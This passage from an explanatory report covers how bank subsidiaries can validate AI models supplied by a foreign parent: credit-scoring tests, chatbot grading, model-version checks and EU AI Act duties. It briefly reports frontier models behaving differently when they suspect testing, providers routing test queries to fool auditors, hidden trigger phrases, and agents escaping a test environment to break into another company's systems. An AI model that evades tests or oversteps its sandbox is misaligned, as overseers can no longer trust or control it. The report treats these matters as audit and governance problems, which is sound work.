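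The subsidiary therefore probably cannot rely on its American parent's validation if the parent does only what SR 26-2 describes. If the parent has voluntarily validated the assistant to the PRA's standard, the subsidiary may rely on that validation for the parts the parent built. Either way, the subsidiary has to test how the assistant answers British customers. The parent determines how much other work is left for the subsidiary, possibly before anyone in London has heard of the assistant.

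### India expects banks to arrange their own validation

The Reserve Bank of India issued final model-risk guidance on 3 December 2026, according to EconoTimes' *RBI Issues Model-Risk Guidance Covering AI and Third-Party Systems*. It covers commercial banks, including foreign ones, and many other financial companies. They are accountable for the results of every model they use and should arrange independent validation even if the provider has supplied its own. Models ranked high-risk need approval from the board's risk committee.

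The Reserve Bank of India's first draft of the guidance, published in August 2024, covered only credit models. By June 2026 the bank had widened the draft to all models because banks were using them, and AI in particular, in many more decisions, according to its *RBI invites public comments on the draft Guidance on Regulatory Principles* (2026).

The June draft, the Reserve Bank of India's *Guidance on Regulatory Principles for Model Risk Management, 2026* (2026), went further than the PRA on contracts. Under the draft, a bank's contract for a third-party model should provide enough technical documentation to validate the model, audit rights for the bank and its supervisor, and arrangements for continuity and exit. If the provider of an AI model does not disclose enough, the bank should assess and reduce the resulting risks, for example by limiting the model's use. For important AI models,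 the bank should also consider the risk that the provider's updates change how the model behaves.

Suppose the American bank in the example also owned a subsidiary in India. A right to audit the parent would be of limited use for the assistant unless the laboratory also agreed to let Indian supervisors or their experts examine its work. The American bank probably did not ask for that when it negotiated the contract.

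The Reserve Bank of India's draft distinguished models that a bank develops itself from models that it obtains from third parties, and allowed for mixtures, but did not deal with models from a parent or head office. For a subsidiary, a parent's model looks like a third party's, so the subsidiary would have to validate it even if the parent had already done so. For a branch, a head-office model looks like the bank's own, so validators at head office could arguably validate it. This distinction is important because most foreign banks in India operate through branches.

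The Indian approach is simpler than the British one because a subsidiary does not have to prove that its parent's framework is good enough, but it costs more because each subsidiary has to validate the same design again. The British conditions let the subsidiary concentrate on what is different in its own market, provided the parent's work is sound.

| | Britain: SS1/23 | United States: SR 26-2 | India: 2026 guidance |
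|---|---|---|---|
| Date | In effect from May 2024 | April 2026 | Final text issued December 2026 |
| Banks covered | British-incorporated banks with approved capital models | Mainly those with over $30 billion in assets | Commercial banks, including foreign banks, and many other financial companies |
| Generative AI | Banks often treat it as covered | Outside | Covered in the June draft |
| Relying on a parent's validation | Allowed on three conditions | Not mentioned | Not mentioned in the June draft; a third-party provider's own validation is not enough |

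### Canada, Singapore, Hong Kong and the euro area

Canada's bank supervisor published its final Guideline E-23 on model risk in September 2025, and it takes effect in May 2027. The guideline covers AI methods, so a Canadian subsidiary will probably have a similar gap to fill if its American parent's model framework leaves out the assistant.

In November 2025, the Monetary Authority of Singapore proposed AI risk guidelines for all the financial institutions it regulates. They would cover generative AI and AI agents, and institutions would have a year to comply once the guidelines were final. Under the Hong Kong Monetary Authority's 2019 principles, a bank's board and senior management are accountable for its AI applications, and the bank should oversee any outside developer.

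The European Central Bank's guide to internal models, revised in July 2025 to cover machine learning, concerns models that banks use to calculate capital. The guide could apply to the scoring model if a euro area subsidiary used it for that purpose, but it would not apply to the assistant.

### Technology suppliers in the same group

Banks must also follow rules on technology suppliers, which can apply even if a supervisor does not count the system as a model. In Britain these are the PRA's outsourcing requirements, which cover suppliers in the same group.

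The EU takes a similar view in the Digital Operational Resilience Act, which has applied to banks, insurers and other financial firms since January 2025. According to its preamble, firms should not automatically treat a supplier in their own group as less risky than an outsider, though they may consider any greater control they have over it. The firm remains fully responsible for meeting its obligations. If the service supports a critical or important function, the contract must give the firm and its supervisors rights of access, inspection and audit, and the firm needs a plan for leaving the supplier.

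An assistant that headquarters hosts and supplies continuously would ordinarily count as a technology service under the Act. If the American bank had an Irish subsidiary that used the assistant for a critical function, the contract between the bank and the subsidiary would have to give the Irish supervisor a right of audit. The scope of that right would depend partly on the bank's contract with the laboratory.

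European authorities can also designate outside technology suppliers as critical and oversee them directly, but not a company that mainly provides technology to its own group, as SABIS did for Sabadell and TSB. They have to put pressure on such a company mainly through the bank it serves.

### What banks told British supervisors about AI they did not build

The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) met chief risk officers from 21 firms on 20 and 22 October 2025 to discuss AI under SS1/23 (*The PRA holds model risk management roundtable on artificial intelligence*, 2025). QA Financial reported that the subjects included outsourced models and third-party AI. The PRA published its slides from the sessions but not the firms' replies.

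The Bank of England (2026) gives a fuller record of firms' opinions, summarising three other meetings in late 2025 without naming the speakers. One meeting was for large international banks, one for newer banks and larger ones focused on Britain, and one for insurers. Several participants said the usual approach to validation would not last as generative and agentic AI spread. They thought banks could no longer depend on understanding how a model turns inputs into outputs, and should put more effort into testing, monitoring and limiting what whole systems do.

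Another problem was that contract negotiations with AI providers were slow because some providers knew little about the rules regulated firms must follow. Some participants expected the market to develop minimum standards eventually, and several suggested that the Bank could bring financial and technology firms together to agree on them sooner. Some also thought that changing providers could become harder once AI agents were built into a firm's main processes. That would make it harder for a subsidiary to refuse the group's model.

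Before the American agencies took generative AI out of their model guidance, international firms complained that differences between the British, American and EU approaches raised their costs and kept them from extending AI systems across borders.

In the Bank of England's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium Minutes* (2025) for October, members listed disruption from model updates and reliance on a few AI providers among their main risks. In slides from the same month, the Prudential Regulation Authority told banks that checking a self-adjusting AI model every six months might not be often enough, and that they should consider keeping an approved substitute ready in case a model suddenly deteriorates. A subsidiary that waits for a half-yearly report from headquarters could spend months using a model that no longer works as it did when the parent validated it.

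As validation comes to depend more on testing outcomes, a change that members of the consortium also favoured in June 2026, a subsidiary can take less of it from its parent. A parent's tests of how the assistant answers American customers are much less useful in London than its examination of a model's design.

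## What a subsidiary can test without seeing inside the model

A subsidiary with only black-box access to a model can measure how well it works on local customers and can usually limit the harm when it works badly. The subsidiary often cannot find out why the model fails, and it cannot rule out rare failures that its tests missed. These limits matter little for the scoring model in the invented example if the subsidiary has a few thousand local loans to test it on. They matter more for the customer assistant, which can go wrong in many more ways.

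How much the subsidiary can test also depends on its records. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) sorts investigators by their access and puts a company that deploys someone else's model in a middle category. Such a company lacks the weights and training data but has the logs, instructions and configuration. In the example, that company is the American bank. The British subsidiary is in the same position only if its parent passes on the logs and instructions; otherwise it knows little more about its assistant than a customer does.

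### Counting defaults

Say the British subsidiary has made 4,000 loans, and the scoring model gave them an average default probability of 1.5 percent. That implies 60 defaults, but after a year there have been 78. If the model were right and borrowers defaulted independently, 78 or more defaults would occur only a little over 1 percent of the time. The validator can be fairly confident that the model underestimates British risk. Multiplying the predictions by an overlay of 78/60, or 1.3, corrects the average without retraining the model.

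The 1.3 multiplier is uncertain. With only 78 defaults, the right value could plausibly be anywhere from just above 1.0 to about 1.6, so the subsidiary should recalculate it each year. Defaults also cluster in recessions, which makes 78 less surprising than the calculation implies.

The validator should also check where the extra defaults came from. Suppose the loans the model rated safest produced 30 defaults against an expected 10, and the rest produced 48 against an expected 50. A uniform 30% overlay would predict 13 defaults among the safest loans and 65 among the rest, which is too low for the first group and too high for the second.

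The same test is nearly useless for a small portfolio of safe loans. With 300 loans at a predicted default rate of 0.5 percent, the subsidiary expects 1.5 defaults. Tests are commonly designed to raise a false alarm no more than 5 percent of the time, which here requires at least five defaults, because four or more would occur about 6.5 percent of the time even if the prediction were right. If the true default rate were double the prediction, the subsidiary would see five or more defaults only about 18 percent of the time. Otherwise, its validator would truthfully report no significant evidence of a problem.

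A board could easily mistake that report for good news, so the validator should state the chance of detection next to the result. With 2,000 such loans, the test would detect a doubling about 84 percent of the time, but a subsidiary that makes 300 a year would need almost seven years to make that many.

The subsidiary can learn sooner by investigating after four defaults, which raises the chance of detecting a doubling in the default rate to about 35 percent. This produces a few more false alarms, which is acceptable if each one leads only to an extra review. The subsidiary can also track something more common than default, such as missed payments. If the parent has found that 3 percent of similar borrowers miss a payment in their first six months, the subsidiary would detect a rise to 6 percent in 300 loans about 80 percent of the time. Missed payments are an imperfect substitute for defaults,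 since many borrowers who miss one go on to repay.

### How hospitals tested a sepsis alarm they could not open

American hospitals have tested a proprietary model in much the same way. Epic Systems, which supplies hospital record software, released a model in 2018 to predict sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection, and hundreds of hospitals installed it. In 2021 researchers compared its scores with patients' outcomes. The model caught 33 percent of sepsis cases, and 12 percent of its alerts were correct, according to *Physiological Data Integration and Predictive Modeling in Intensive Care*.

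The model's AUC was 0.63. AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen patient who develops sepsis scores higher than a randomly chosen patient who does not, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reported results elsewhere ranging from 0.47 to 0.83. A hospital that relied on another hospital's test could have greatly overestimated or underestimated how well the model would perform on its own patients.

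Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model in 2022. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 227,091 patient visits at four health systems. The test required only the model's scores and the patients' records.

| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visits with sepsis | 5.9% | 7.1% | 3.7% | 2.2% |
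| AUC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Alert threshold that catches 60% of cases (scores run from 0 to 100) | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Alerts that are correct at that threshold | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |

The second version beat the first at every site, but the sites needed different thresholds. If Michigan had used Emory's threshold of 37, it would have caught fewer than 60 percent of its cases. Every site had already retrained the model on its own past patients, which did not make the results uniform and may even have contributed to the differences in threshold. All four sites were in one country, and a scoring model used across a border has to work under more varied conditions.

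The model's measured performance also depended on how its scores were evaluated. The model scores each patient every 15 minutes. Wong and colleagues found an AUC at Emory of 0.90 when they evaluated the model once per visit, and 0.76 when they evaluated every score separately over the whole stay. A parent could truthfully send its subsidiary either figure. The subsidiary should ask whether the figure is per visit or per score, because a nurse who responds to each alert will see different performance from an analyst who reviews each visit.

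Accuracy did not guarantee usefulness. At Emory, correct alerts came a median of 1.4 hours before clinicians first showed signs of suspecting sepsis. At Michigan, where the model was least accurate, the median was 7.1 hours.

### Changing the inputs and building a rival model

A validator can get a result from a sensitivity test the same day, without waiting months or years for loan outcomes. The validator takes 1,000 past applications, changes one input in each, and compares the scores. If adding £30,000 of student debt raises the average default probability from 2 to 3.5 percent, the American model is treating British student loans like ordinary debt.

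Testing five values for each of thirty inputs takes 150 queries per applicant if the validator changes one input at a time, but testing every combination of those values would take more than 900 billion billion. Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, point out that auditors must choose which inputs to try, and that their choices bias the results. They also share the PRA's doubts about methods that explain a model from its outputs.

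A subsidiary can answer some questions about a model using only its outputs. In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) trained 1,650 small classifiers with different gaps between the average predictions for two groups of people, then measured how accurately an auditor could estimate each gap. More queries cut the average error by 0.04 to 0.10 once the auditor had enough computing power to use them, while access to the classifier's internal layers cut it by only 0.01 to 0.03. This makes sense because the gap is a difference between two averages of the model's outputs.

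These classifiers had only five inputs each, but the same reasoning applies to credit scores. The British subsidiary could compare the average scores of men and women without help from headquarters, provided it knew which applicants were men and which were women.

The subsidiary can also compare the group's model with a challenger, a second model that it builds or buys. A common rule of thumb is to have at least ten defaults per input, so the subsidiary's 78 defaults would support a model with about seven inputs. If this crude model ranks British borrowers better than the American model with its thirty inputs, the American model is probably missing something local. A British credit bureau's score would also serve as a challenger. Staff can then read the files of the borrowers on whom the two models disagree most.

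A challenger model built from the subsidiary's own loans learns only from people whom the American model accepted. To learn about the others, the subsidiary could lend £1,000 each to 200 applicants who narrowly missed the cut-off. If 6 percent default and repay nothing, the experiment costs £12,000 before counting the interest the other borrowers pay, which might be a small cost for a lender that uses an imported model to refuse thousands of people a year.

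### Testing the assistant in the customers' language

The subsidiary's staff could test the assistant by grading its answers to 400 real questions from British customers against a written standard. The main weakness of this test is its small sample. Even if the assistant makes no serious errors in 400 replies, the subsidiary can be 95 percent confident only that the serious error rate is below about 0.75 percent, which could still mean up to about 1,500 serious errors in 200,000 conversations a year.

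Language also makes testing harder for subsidiaries in most countries. National AI institutes have tried to solve this problem together, and Korea AISI, South Korea's AI safety institute, has summarised their first two exercises. In the first, in 2024, the United States, Britain, Singapore and Japan led tests of Meta's Llama 3.1 on existing sets of questions, including school mathematics and reading comprehension. The institutes concluded that they could test across languages but would need to agree on methods.

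The second exercise tested Mistral Large and Google's Gemma 2 in ten languages. It examined how well models follow safety rules in different languages, according to Australia's Department of Industry in *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025). Singapore, Japan and Britain led it, and institutes or government offices from Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Kenya and South Korea took part. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, describes the participants' methods.

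According to Korea AISI, the institutes found that grading was inherently subjective, translations were imperfect, and automatic grading had limits. Any subsidiary would face the same difficulties. A later exercise by the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (2026) moved on to AI agents.

A subsidiary can avoid the translation problem by writing its test questions locally. If a Japanese subsidiary translated its American parent's questions, it would mostly learn how the assistant answers Americans' questions in Japanese. Its own customers ask about different products and phrase their complaints differently.

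Grading is harder to fix. Two members of staff should grade the same sample independently, because frequent disagreement means the written standard is too vague. If the subsidiary uses another AI model to grade 2,000 replies, staff should check some of them by hand. If they disagree with the automatic grader on 20 out of 200 replies, the grader may be wrong 10 percent of the time, so the board can conclude little when it reports errors in 3 percent of replies.

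### Is it the same model as last month?

The subsidiary can compare versions of the model by keeping a fixed set of questions to ask each one. For example, the old version of an assistant answers 470 of 500 test questions correctly and the new one answers 475, so headquarters reports an improvement. The subsidiary compares the answers one by one and finds that the new version corrected 20 old mistakes and made 15 new ones. If the versions were equally good, a split at least that uneven would occur by chance about half the time. If 12 of the 15 new mistakes concern missed payments, the British board has reason to object to the update even though the total score rose.

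The subsidiary can run last year's applicants through both versions of the scoring model. It sees immediately who would move from acceptance to refusal, and it can start checking which version better predicted defaults on last year's loans. Hospitals did something similar with the sepsis alarm, running the old version silently while the new one produced the alerts.

These comparisons assume that the subsidiary knows which version it is testing. A service may advertise one model and run another. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) explain in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* that a provider might substitute a cheaper model to save money, or move requests to a less busy variant when demand is high. They tested ways for a customer to detect such a switch.

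Asking the model its name worked poorly, because models usually gave only a family name and a developer, and an instruction to claim another identity generally fooled the test. Classifiers that learn each model's writing style can tell unrelated models apart about 98 percent of the time, according to earlier work that Cai and colleagues cite. But the classifiers were right only about half the time, no better than guessing, when a provider ran the same model with its weights stored less precisely, which is cheaper.

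*API-TAIL* (TokenRhythm Technologies, 2026) describes a stronger test. The auditor sends the service 200 requests and runs the genuine model on its own computers to score how unlikely each reply would be from that model. Honest providers use different settings, which shift all the scores together, so the method adjusts for that shift before counting the replies that still look out of place.

The company tested the method on 26 honest services, and the false-alarm rate was at most 7 percent for each. When the company simulated a provider that answered a tenth of requests with another model, the method detected the substitution at least 69 percent of the time in 13 of 16 settings. It failed completely in one setting, where the substitute was the previous release of the same model. A subsidiary might most want to catch that substitution, since a supplier could easily leave some customers on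 an older release.

The method also requires the claimed model's weights. The British subsidiary could use it if the assistant ran on a model with published weights, but a laboratory that licenses a frontier model usually keeps the weights private. The subsidiary would then have to rely on its fixed questions, which can reveal that something changed but not what the service is now running.

A determined provider can also defeat these tests. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) describes how a provider could spot unusual test queries and send only those to the genuine model, much as Volkswagen's software recognised an official emissions test. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) describes how recent frontier models often suspect they are being tested and sometimes behave differently when they do, which weakens any test from outside.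 The subsidiary can reduce both problems by grading a random sample of real conversations as well as its prepared questions.

### What outside tests miss

Casper and colleagues argue that black-box tests can reveal a failure but cannot rule one out. These tests are especially unreliable for failures that ordinary test sets do not trigger, such as a hidden instruction that changes a model's behaviour when a particular phrase appears.

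Black-box tests also make it hard to study a system's parts separately. If the assistant refuses to discuss a dead customer's account, the cause could be the laboratory's model, the American bank's instructions or a filter between them. The subsidiary sees the same refusal in each case, so it does not know whom to ask for a correction.

Goyal and colleagues simulated a developer that misled auditors by answering their queries with the model's responses to different inputs. Auditors who saw only the final decisions did no better than guessing, however many queries they made. Seeing the raw score behind each decision helped, as did seeing some of the model's internal layers. This finding matters more when the supplier has something to hide, since a parent acting in good faith has no reason to fake answers.

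Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, argue that an informative audit requires at least black-box access, because it works for any kind of model and lets the auditor observe what the system does. They leave open when an auditor needs more.

A subsidiary may see things that the developer does not. Internal teams have the deepest technical access, but outside researchers and users often observe behaviour that controlled tests miss, according to *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026). If the assistant keeps giving customers last year's overdraft fee, the subsidiary's complaints department will probably find out before the laboratory's engineers do.

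The two positions are easier to reconcile for a bank than for an agency that looks for dangerous abilities in frontier models. Many of the advantages of weight access that Casper and colleagues list concern deliberate attacks on a model, or harmful abilities that further training could bring out. A British lender mostly wants to know whether the system treats its customers correctly, and it can test much of that from outside. But it lacks background information, such as who is represented in the training data and which tests the developer has already run.

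### Remedies that do not need retraining

When a test finds a fault, the subsidiary can change how it uses the model even if it cannot change the model.

| What the subsidiary finds | What it can do | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Defaults are 30 percent above prediction at every score | Apply an overlay or a stricter cut-off | Any errors in the ranking |
| The model misjudges self-employed applicants | Set a separate cut-off for them, or assess them without the model | Slower decisions for that group |
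| The assistant gives wrong answers about missed payments | Pass those questions to staff | Questions that the filter does not recognise |
| The assistant got worse after an update | Return to the earlier version | The laboratory may retire that version |
| There are too few cases to tell | Cap the amount lent, and review a sample by hand | Uncertainty, until more outcomes arrive |

Changing the lending threshold is the easiest remedy. If the British subsidiary lends to anyone whose predicted default probability is below 4 percent, lowering the threshold to about 3.1 percent has the same effect on who gets a loan as an overlay that multiplies the predictions by 1.3. The overlay is better if the subsidiary also uses the predictions to set prices or capital.

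Human review works only if people have time for it. A subsidiary that receives 40,000 applications a year and refers 5 percent of them to staff creates 2,000 reviews, or about eight per working day. Hospital staff at Michigan had a harder task, because nearly seven in eight sepsis alerts were false at the threshold that caught 60 percent of cases. Staff who receive so many false alerts may stop reading them. Wong and colleagues suggest suppressing repeat alerts for the same patient, and they simulated doing so for eight hours after each alert. A lender should also record how often its reviewers overrule the model. If they never overrule it in 2,000 cases, they are probably approving its decisions without checking them.

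A subsidiary that stays on the version it validated will miss the developer's corrections, and it can stay only until the developer retires that version. It therefore needs notice of changes as well. If two people each grade the same 500 answers at five minutes an answer, the work takes about 83 hours in total, or 11 working days for one person. A month's notice would leave time for the grading, some investigation and a board decision, but a week's notice would not. The notice should cover changes to the instructions and documents around the model as well as to the model itself.

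A fallback keeps the subsidiary operating while it argues with headquarters. For the scoring model, it could be the old scorecard. The subsidiary should run the scorecard on a few hundred applications a month so that staff remember how to use it and can see whether it still works. For the assistant, the fallback could be a smaller model with a narrower task, or people answering the phone. A fallback costs money every year and may never be needed, so headquarters will be tempted to cut it.

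If the subsidiary has a fallback, it can set a limit before launch. For example, it could commit to stop using the scoring model for new loans if defaults exceed 1.5 times the prediction and the excess is unlikely to be due to chance. Headquarters will find it harder to dismiss a limit it accepted in advance than an objection a local manager raises after launch. ANZ's New Zealand representatives had no such agreement to rely on when the group's committees changed its models.

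### Inspecting the model at the developer's premises

If outside tests leave an important question open, the subsidiary can ask for deeper access. For the scoring model, this may cost little more than a flight for its validator to visit headquarters, read the code, and ask which borrowers are in the training data. The bank's trade secrets stay within the group, though the American borrowers' records may need protection.

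If a laboratory lets a customer inspect a frontier model, a leak could give competitors its trade secrets or give criminals a powerful system. Casper and colleagues describe ways to reduce this risk. An auditor could work in a secure room on the developer's premises, run tests through an interface that never releases the weights, or develop tests on a mock version of the model for the developer to run on the real one. Financial auditors already handle confidential information under contracts and professional rules, and the International Atomic Energy Agency sends more than 300 inspectors into nuclear facilities. These precedents are encouraging, but AI auditors mostly lack the institutions and laws that support financial auditors and nuclear inspectors.

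The main argument for looking inside the model is that some evidence exists only there. Goyal and colleagues trained detectors to recognise when four openly available language models were lying. Without access to the models' internal layers, the detectors' average AUC was 0.90 from 3,000 examples. With access to one internal layer, it was 0.92 from only 100 examples and 0.98 from 3,000. Apollo Research, which tests frontier models for deception, wants outside evaluators to have the same access as a developer's own testers, unless the developer can show that they do not need it.

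The same experiments also support the opposing argument. The first internal layer helped a lot, but each further layer raised the AUC by 0.01 or less. When Goyal and colleagues tested the detectors on kinds of lies that were not in the training data, the average AUC fell from 0.99 to 0.67, even with full access and the most data. An inspector could therefore get an impressive result in the laboratory that does not apply to the bank's own customers.

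Inspections also take up scarce specialists' time. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) acknowledge in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that keeping outsiders away from a model before its release minimises security risks and demands on staff, but they also describe how black-box access limits evaluators' confidence in their results. A British lender that sent its only AI specialist to a laboratory for two weeks would have nobody at home to grade the assistant's answers.

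Even investigators working on a developer's premises may get little access to its model. In 2026 OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Goyal and colleagues report that the only outside investigation consisted of three researchers who spent six days at OpenAI's offices. They had seven questions agreed in advance and could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report. If investigators of a major security incident got no more access than that, a bank's subsidiary with concerns about overdraft fees can expect less.

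Outside auditors' access to a model still depends on the developer's discretion and often goes no further than sending queries, according to Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) in *Frontier AI Auditing*. The developer can refuse further access unless a regulator has the legal power to demand it.

An independent auditor shared by many customers is more realistic than separate inspections. If the American bank has ten subsidiaries that use the assistant, ten inspections would mostly repeat each other and the laboratory would probably refuse them. One auditor could examine the model's design, training data and update process for all ten, and for other banks too. The auditor needs enough independence to publish unwelcome findings, which is difficult if the laboratory chooses and pays it. The subsidiaries should also be able to submit questions and read the full answers, because a report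 that the laboratory edits and headquarters then summarises would resemble the readiness letter that TSB accepted from SABIS.

For the scoring model, the British subsidiary should ask its parent for the documents and a description of the data before considering a visit. For the assistant, it would do better to spend its money on test questions and graders than on access to weights that its staff could not interpret. A shared auditor is worth paying for when the subsidiary needs to know about the laboratory's conduct, such as whether it changes the model without notice or has tested it on British customers.

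## Who is legally responsible under AI and product law, 2024 to 2026

Banking rules make the subsidiary responsible for a model its parent built. The EU's AI Act of 2024, which applies across industries, assigns duties according to what each company did with the system, so one company in a group can have duties for building it and another for using it. A builder outside Europe is not exempt. People harmed by a system may also have a claim against the foreign parent under product liability or negligence law.

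The British subsidiary in the invented example is outside the EU, so suppose the American bank also supplies the scoring model and the customer assistant to a subsidiary in Ireland.

### Provider, deployer, importer and representative

The current definitions are in *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the law firm Osborne Clarke's marked-up copy of the Act. A provider develops an AI system, or has it developed, and supplies it under its own name, even for free. A deployer uses the system in its work. An importer is an EU company that places a system bearing a non-EU company's name on the EU market. An authorised representative is an EU company that a provider appoints in writing to carry out the provider's obligations.

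| Role | Scoring model | Assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Provider | The American bank | The American bank; the laboratory is the provider of the underlying model |
| Deployer | The Irish subsidiary | The Irish subsidiary |
| Importer | Probably nobody, if the subsidiary only uses the model | Probably nobody |
| Authorised representative | An EU company that the American bank appoints | An EU company that the laboratory appoints for its model |

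The scoring model is high-risk under the Act because it evaluates people's creditworthiness. Its provider must document it, run a quality management system, assess whether it meets the Act's requirements, and correct faults. The Irish subsidiary must follow the provider's instructions, assign competent people to oversee the model, and check that any input data it controls are representative. Before first using the model, it must also assess the effect on applicants' fundamental rights, though in similar cases it may reuse the provider's assessment.

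If the subsidiary has reason to think that the model endangers people's health, safety or fundamental rights even when staff follow the instructions, it must stop using it and tell the provider and the authorities. In banking, a local board's right to refuse a group model had little practical force. Under the duty to stop, directors in Dublin could tell headquarters that the law requires them to act.

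Under the Act, a bank meets its duty to monitor an AI system routinely by complying with the financial rules on internal governance. Separate banking rules cover suppliers in the bank's own corporate group.

The assistant is not high-risk if it only answers questions about fees and accounts, but since August 2026 customers must know they are dealing with an AI. The assistant could become high-risk if the American bank connected it to the scoring model to tell customers whether they qualified for a loan. The law firm Slaughter and May's *The EU AI Act* (2026) explains that, under the European Commission's draft guidelines, linked systems count as a single system for the high-risk classification.

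### Does supplying a subsidiary count?

The Act's definitions do not exempt supplies between companies in the same group. A provider puts a system into service when it supplies the system directly to a deployer for first use in the EU, or starts using it there itself. The American bank therefore puts the scoring model into service when it first supplies the model to the Irish subsidiary. If the Irish office were a branch, the American bank would be both provider and deployer.

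It is less clear whether the American bank has also placed the model on the market, which means supplying it on the EU market for the first time in the course of a commercial activity, whether or not anyone pays. A service agreement between the two companies looks commercial to me, but a group could argue that moving software between its own companies is not. This matters because a foreign provider must appoint a representative before making a high-risk system "available on the Union market". The Act does not expressly extend that duty to systems that a provider only puts into service, though a cautious group would appoint a representative anyway.

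According to Apollo Research, the EU AI Act does not obviously cover systems that developers use only internally, but at least four readings of it could include them. Under one reading, the Act would cover a foreign developer that makes an internal system available for its own use in the EU.

The American bank could not avoid the Act by keeping the model in the United States and sending only the scores to Dublin. The Act covers providers and deployers outside the EU if the system's output is used in the EU, and lawmakers included this rule partly to prevent such workarounds. The rule could also cover the British subsidiary if the subsidiary used the model to lend to people in Ireland. Slaughter and May point out that the rule's limits are uncertain. The Commission's guidelines on transparency say that incidental or unforeseeable use in the EU should not trigger the rule on its own, but do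 not make clear how a provider would prove that the use was unforeseeable.

### When the subsidiary becomes the provider

A subsidiary can take on the provider's duties by putting its own name on a high-risk system, using an ordinary system for a high-risk purpose, or making a "substantial modification" to a high-risk system. A substantial modification is a change that the provider's original assessment did not foresee and that affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose.

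| What the Irish subsidiary does | Likely result |
|---|---|
| Applies an overlay or stricter cut-off that the American bank planned for | Remains the deployer |
| Retrains the scoring model on Irish loans without the American bank having planned for it | Probably becomes the provider |
| Puts its own trademark on the scoring model | Becomes the provider, though a contract may allocate the duties differently |
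| Starts using the assistant to recommend whom to lend to | Becomes the provider of a high-risk system |

Rebranding is harder to judge inside a corporate group, because the companies often share one brand. If the American bank owns the trademark on the Irish subsidiary's loan application, the subsidiary has arguably not put its own name on it.

Bank supervisors encourage a subsidiary to adapt a foreign model to local borrowers, but under the rule on modification, a subsidiary that adapts it thoroughly may have to take over the provider's duties for the whole system. The American bank can reduce this risk by describing in its original assessment what subsidiaries may change, how they may retrain the model, and which tests they must run afterwards.

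A subsidiary that becomes the provider also gains a right to the original provider's cooperation. The 2026 amendment specifies that this includes technical documentation, known limitations and failure modes, and targeted access for testing and validation. An ordinary deployer receives instructions for use but has no comparable right to examine the system. Trade secrets remain protected, and an original provider that has clearly ruled out high-risk uses does not have to help. If the American bank's terms prohibit using the assistant for credit decisions, an Irish subsidiary that used it for that purpose would have the provider's duties without the right to assistance.

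*Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), from the Brussels think tank CERRE, called for more clarity about when a modification creates duties for the original provider and how far those duties extend. The European Commission has already issued guidelines for the general-purpose models underneath such systems. As a rule of thumb, a company that modifies a model becomes the provider of the modified version if it uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. For a model trained with 10^25 operations, the threshold would be about 3.3 × 10^24. A bank that trains a frontier model further on its own product documents will use far less.

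### High-risk duties start in December 2027

The EU postponed most of these duties in July 2026 because the technical standards and national authorities were not ready. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) sets the new dates.

| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for providers of general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2026 | Transparency duties and most of the enforcement system |
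| 2 December 2027 | Duties for stand-alone high-risk systems, including credit scoring |
| 2 August 2028 | Duties for high-risk AI in products such as medical devices |

The Irish subsidiary's duties as deployer of the scoring model therefore do not apply until December 2027. The same is true of the rules on importers, on representatives for high-risk systems, and on when a subsidiary becomes the provider of such a system.

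Systems already in use before then are also exempt until the provider significantly changes their design. If the American bank puts the scoring model into service in Ireland in November 2027, it could supply the unchanged model to a German subsidiary in 2029 without meeting the new requirements. This gives headquarters a reason to launch early and to avoid redesigning the model afterwards, even if loan defaults in Ireland suggest that it should.

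### A laboratory's own subsidiary as its representative

The American laboratory must appoint an EU representative for the model behind the assistant, and may choose its own European subsidiary. The representative must verify that the laboratory has written the technical documentation and met its other obligations for the model, keep a copy of the documentation for ten years, and give it to the Commission on request.

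For a high-risk system, the representative must keep for ten years the documentation, the provider's declaration that the system complies, any certificate from an outside assessor, and the provider's contact details. If an authority gives reasons for a request, the representative must also provide logs that the provider controls. These duties do not require the representative to hold the weights or test the system itself.

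The American bank could appoint its Irish subsidiary as representative for the scoring model. The subsidiary would then receive the technical documentation, which it would not receive if it were only a deployer.

Authorities may contact the representative instead of the provider, but they cannot punish it for the provider's violations. Under the Act as adopted in 2024, authorities can fine the representative for a high-risk system only for failing in its own duties. For general-purpose models, the Commission can fine only providers. If the laboratory's European subsidiary lost the documentation, the Commission would have to seek any fine from the laboratory.

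In *Rondon v LexisNexis Risk Solutions* (2021), the English High Court reached a similar conclusion about the representatives that foreign companies appoint under data protection law. A man sued the British representative of an American company in the same group over the American company's use of his data, and the court held that the representative was not liable for the American company's breaches. The case is only an analogy, since it concerned a different law.

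A fine on a subsidiary can still depend on the size of its group. For most breaches of high-risk duties, the maximum is €15 million or 3 percent of the worldwide turnover of the "undertaking", whichever is higher. EU competition law uses that word for a whole economic unit, which can include the parent. In a 2025 case about the Danish furniture chain ILVA, the EU's Court of Justice applied this meaning to data protection fines. If the Irish subsidiary had a turnover of €200 million and its group €50 billion, the maximum would be €15 million based on the subsidiary's turnover but €1.5 billion based on the group's.

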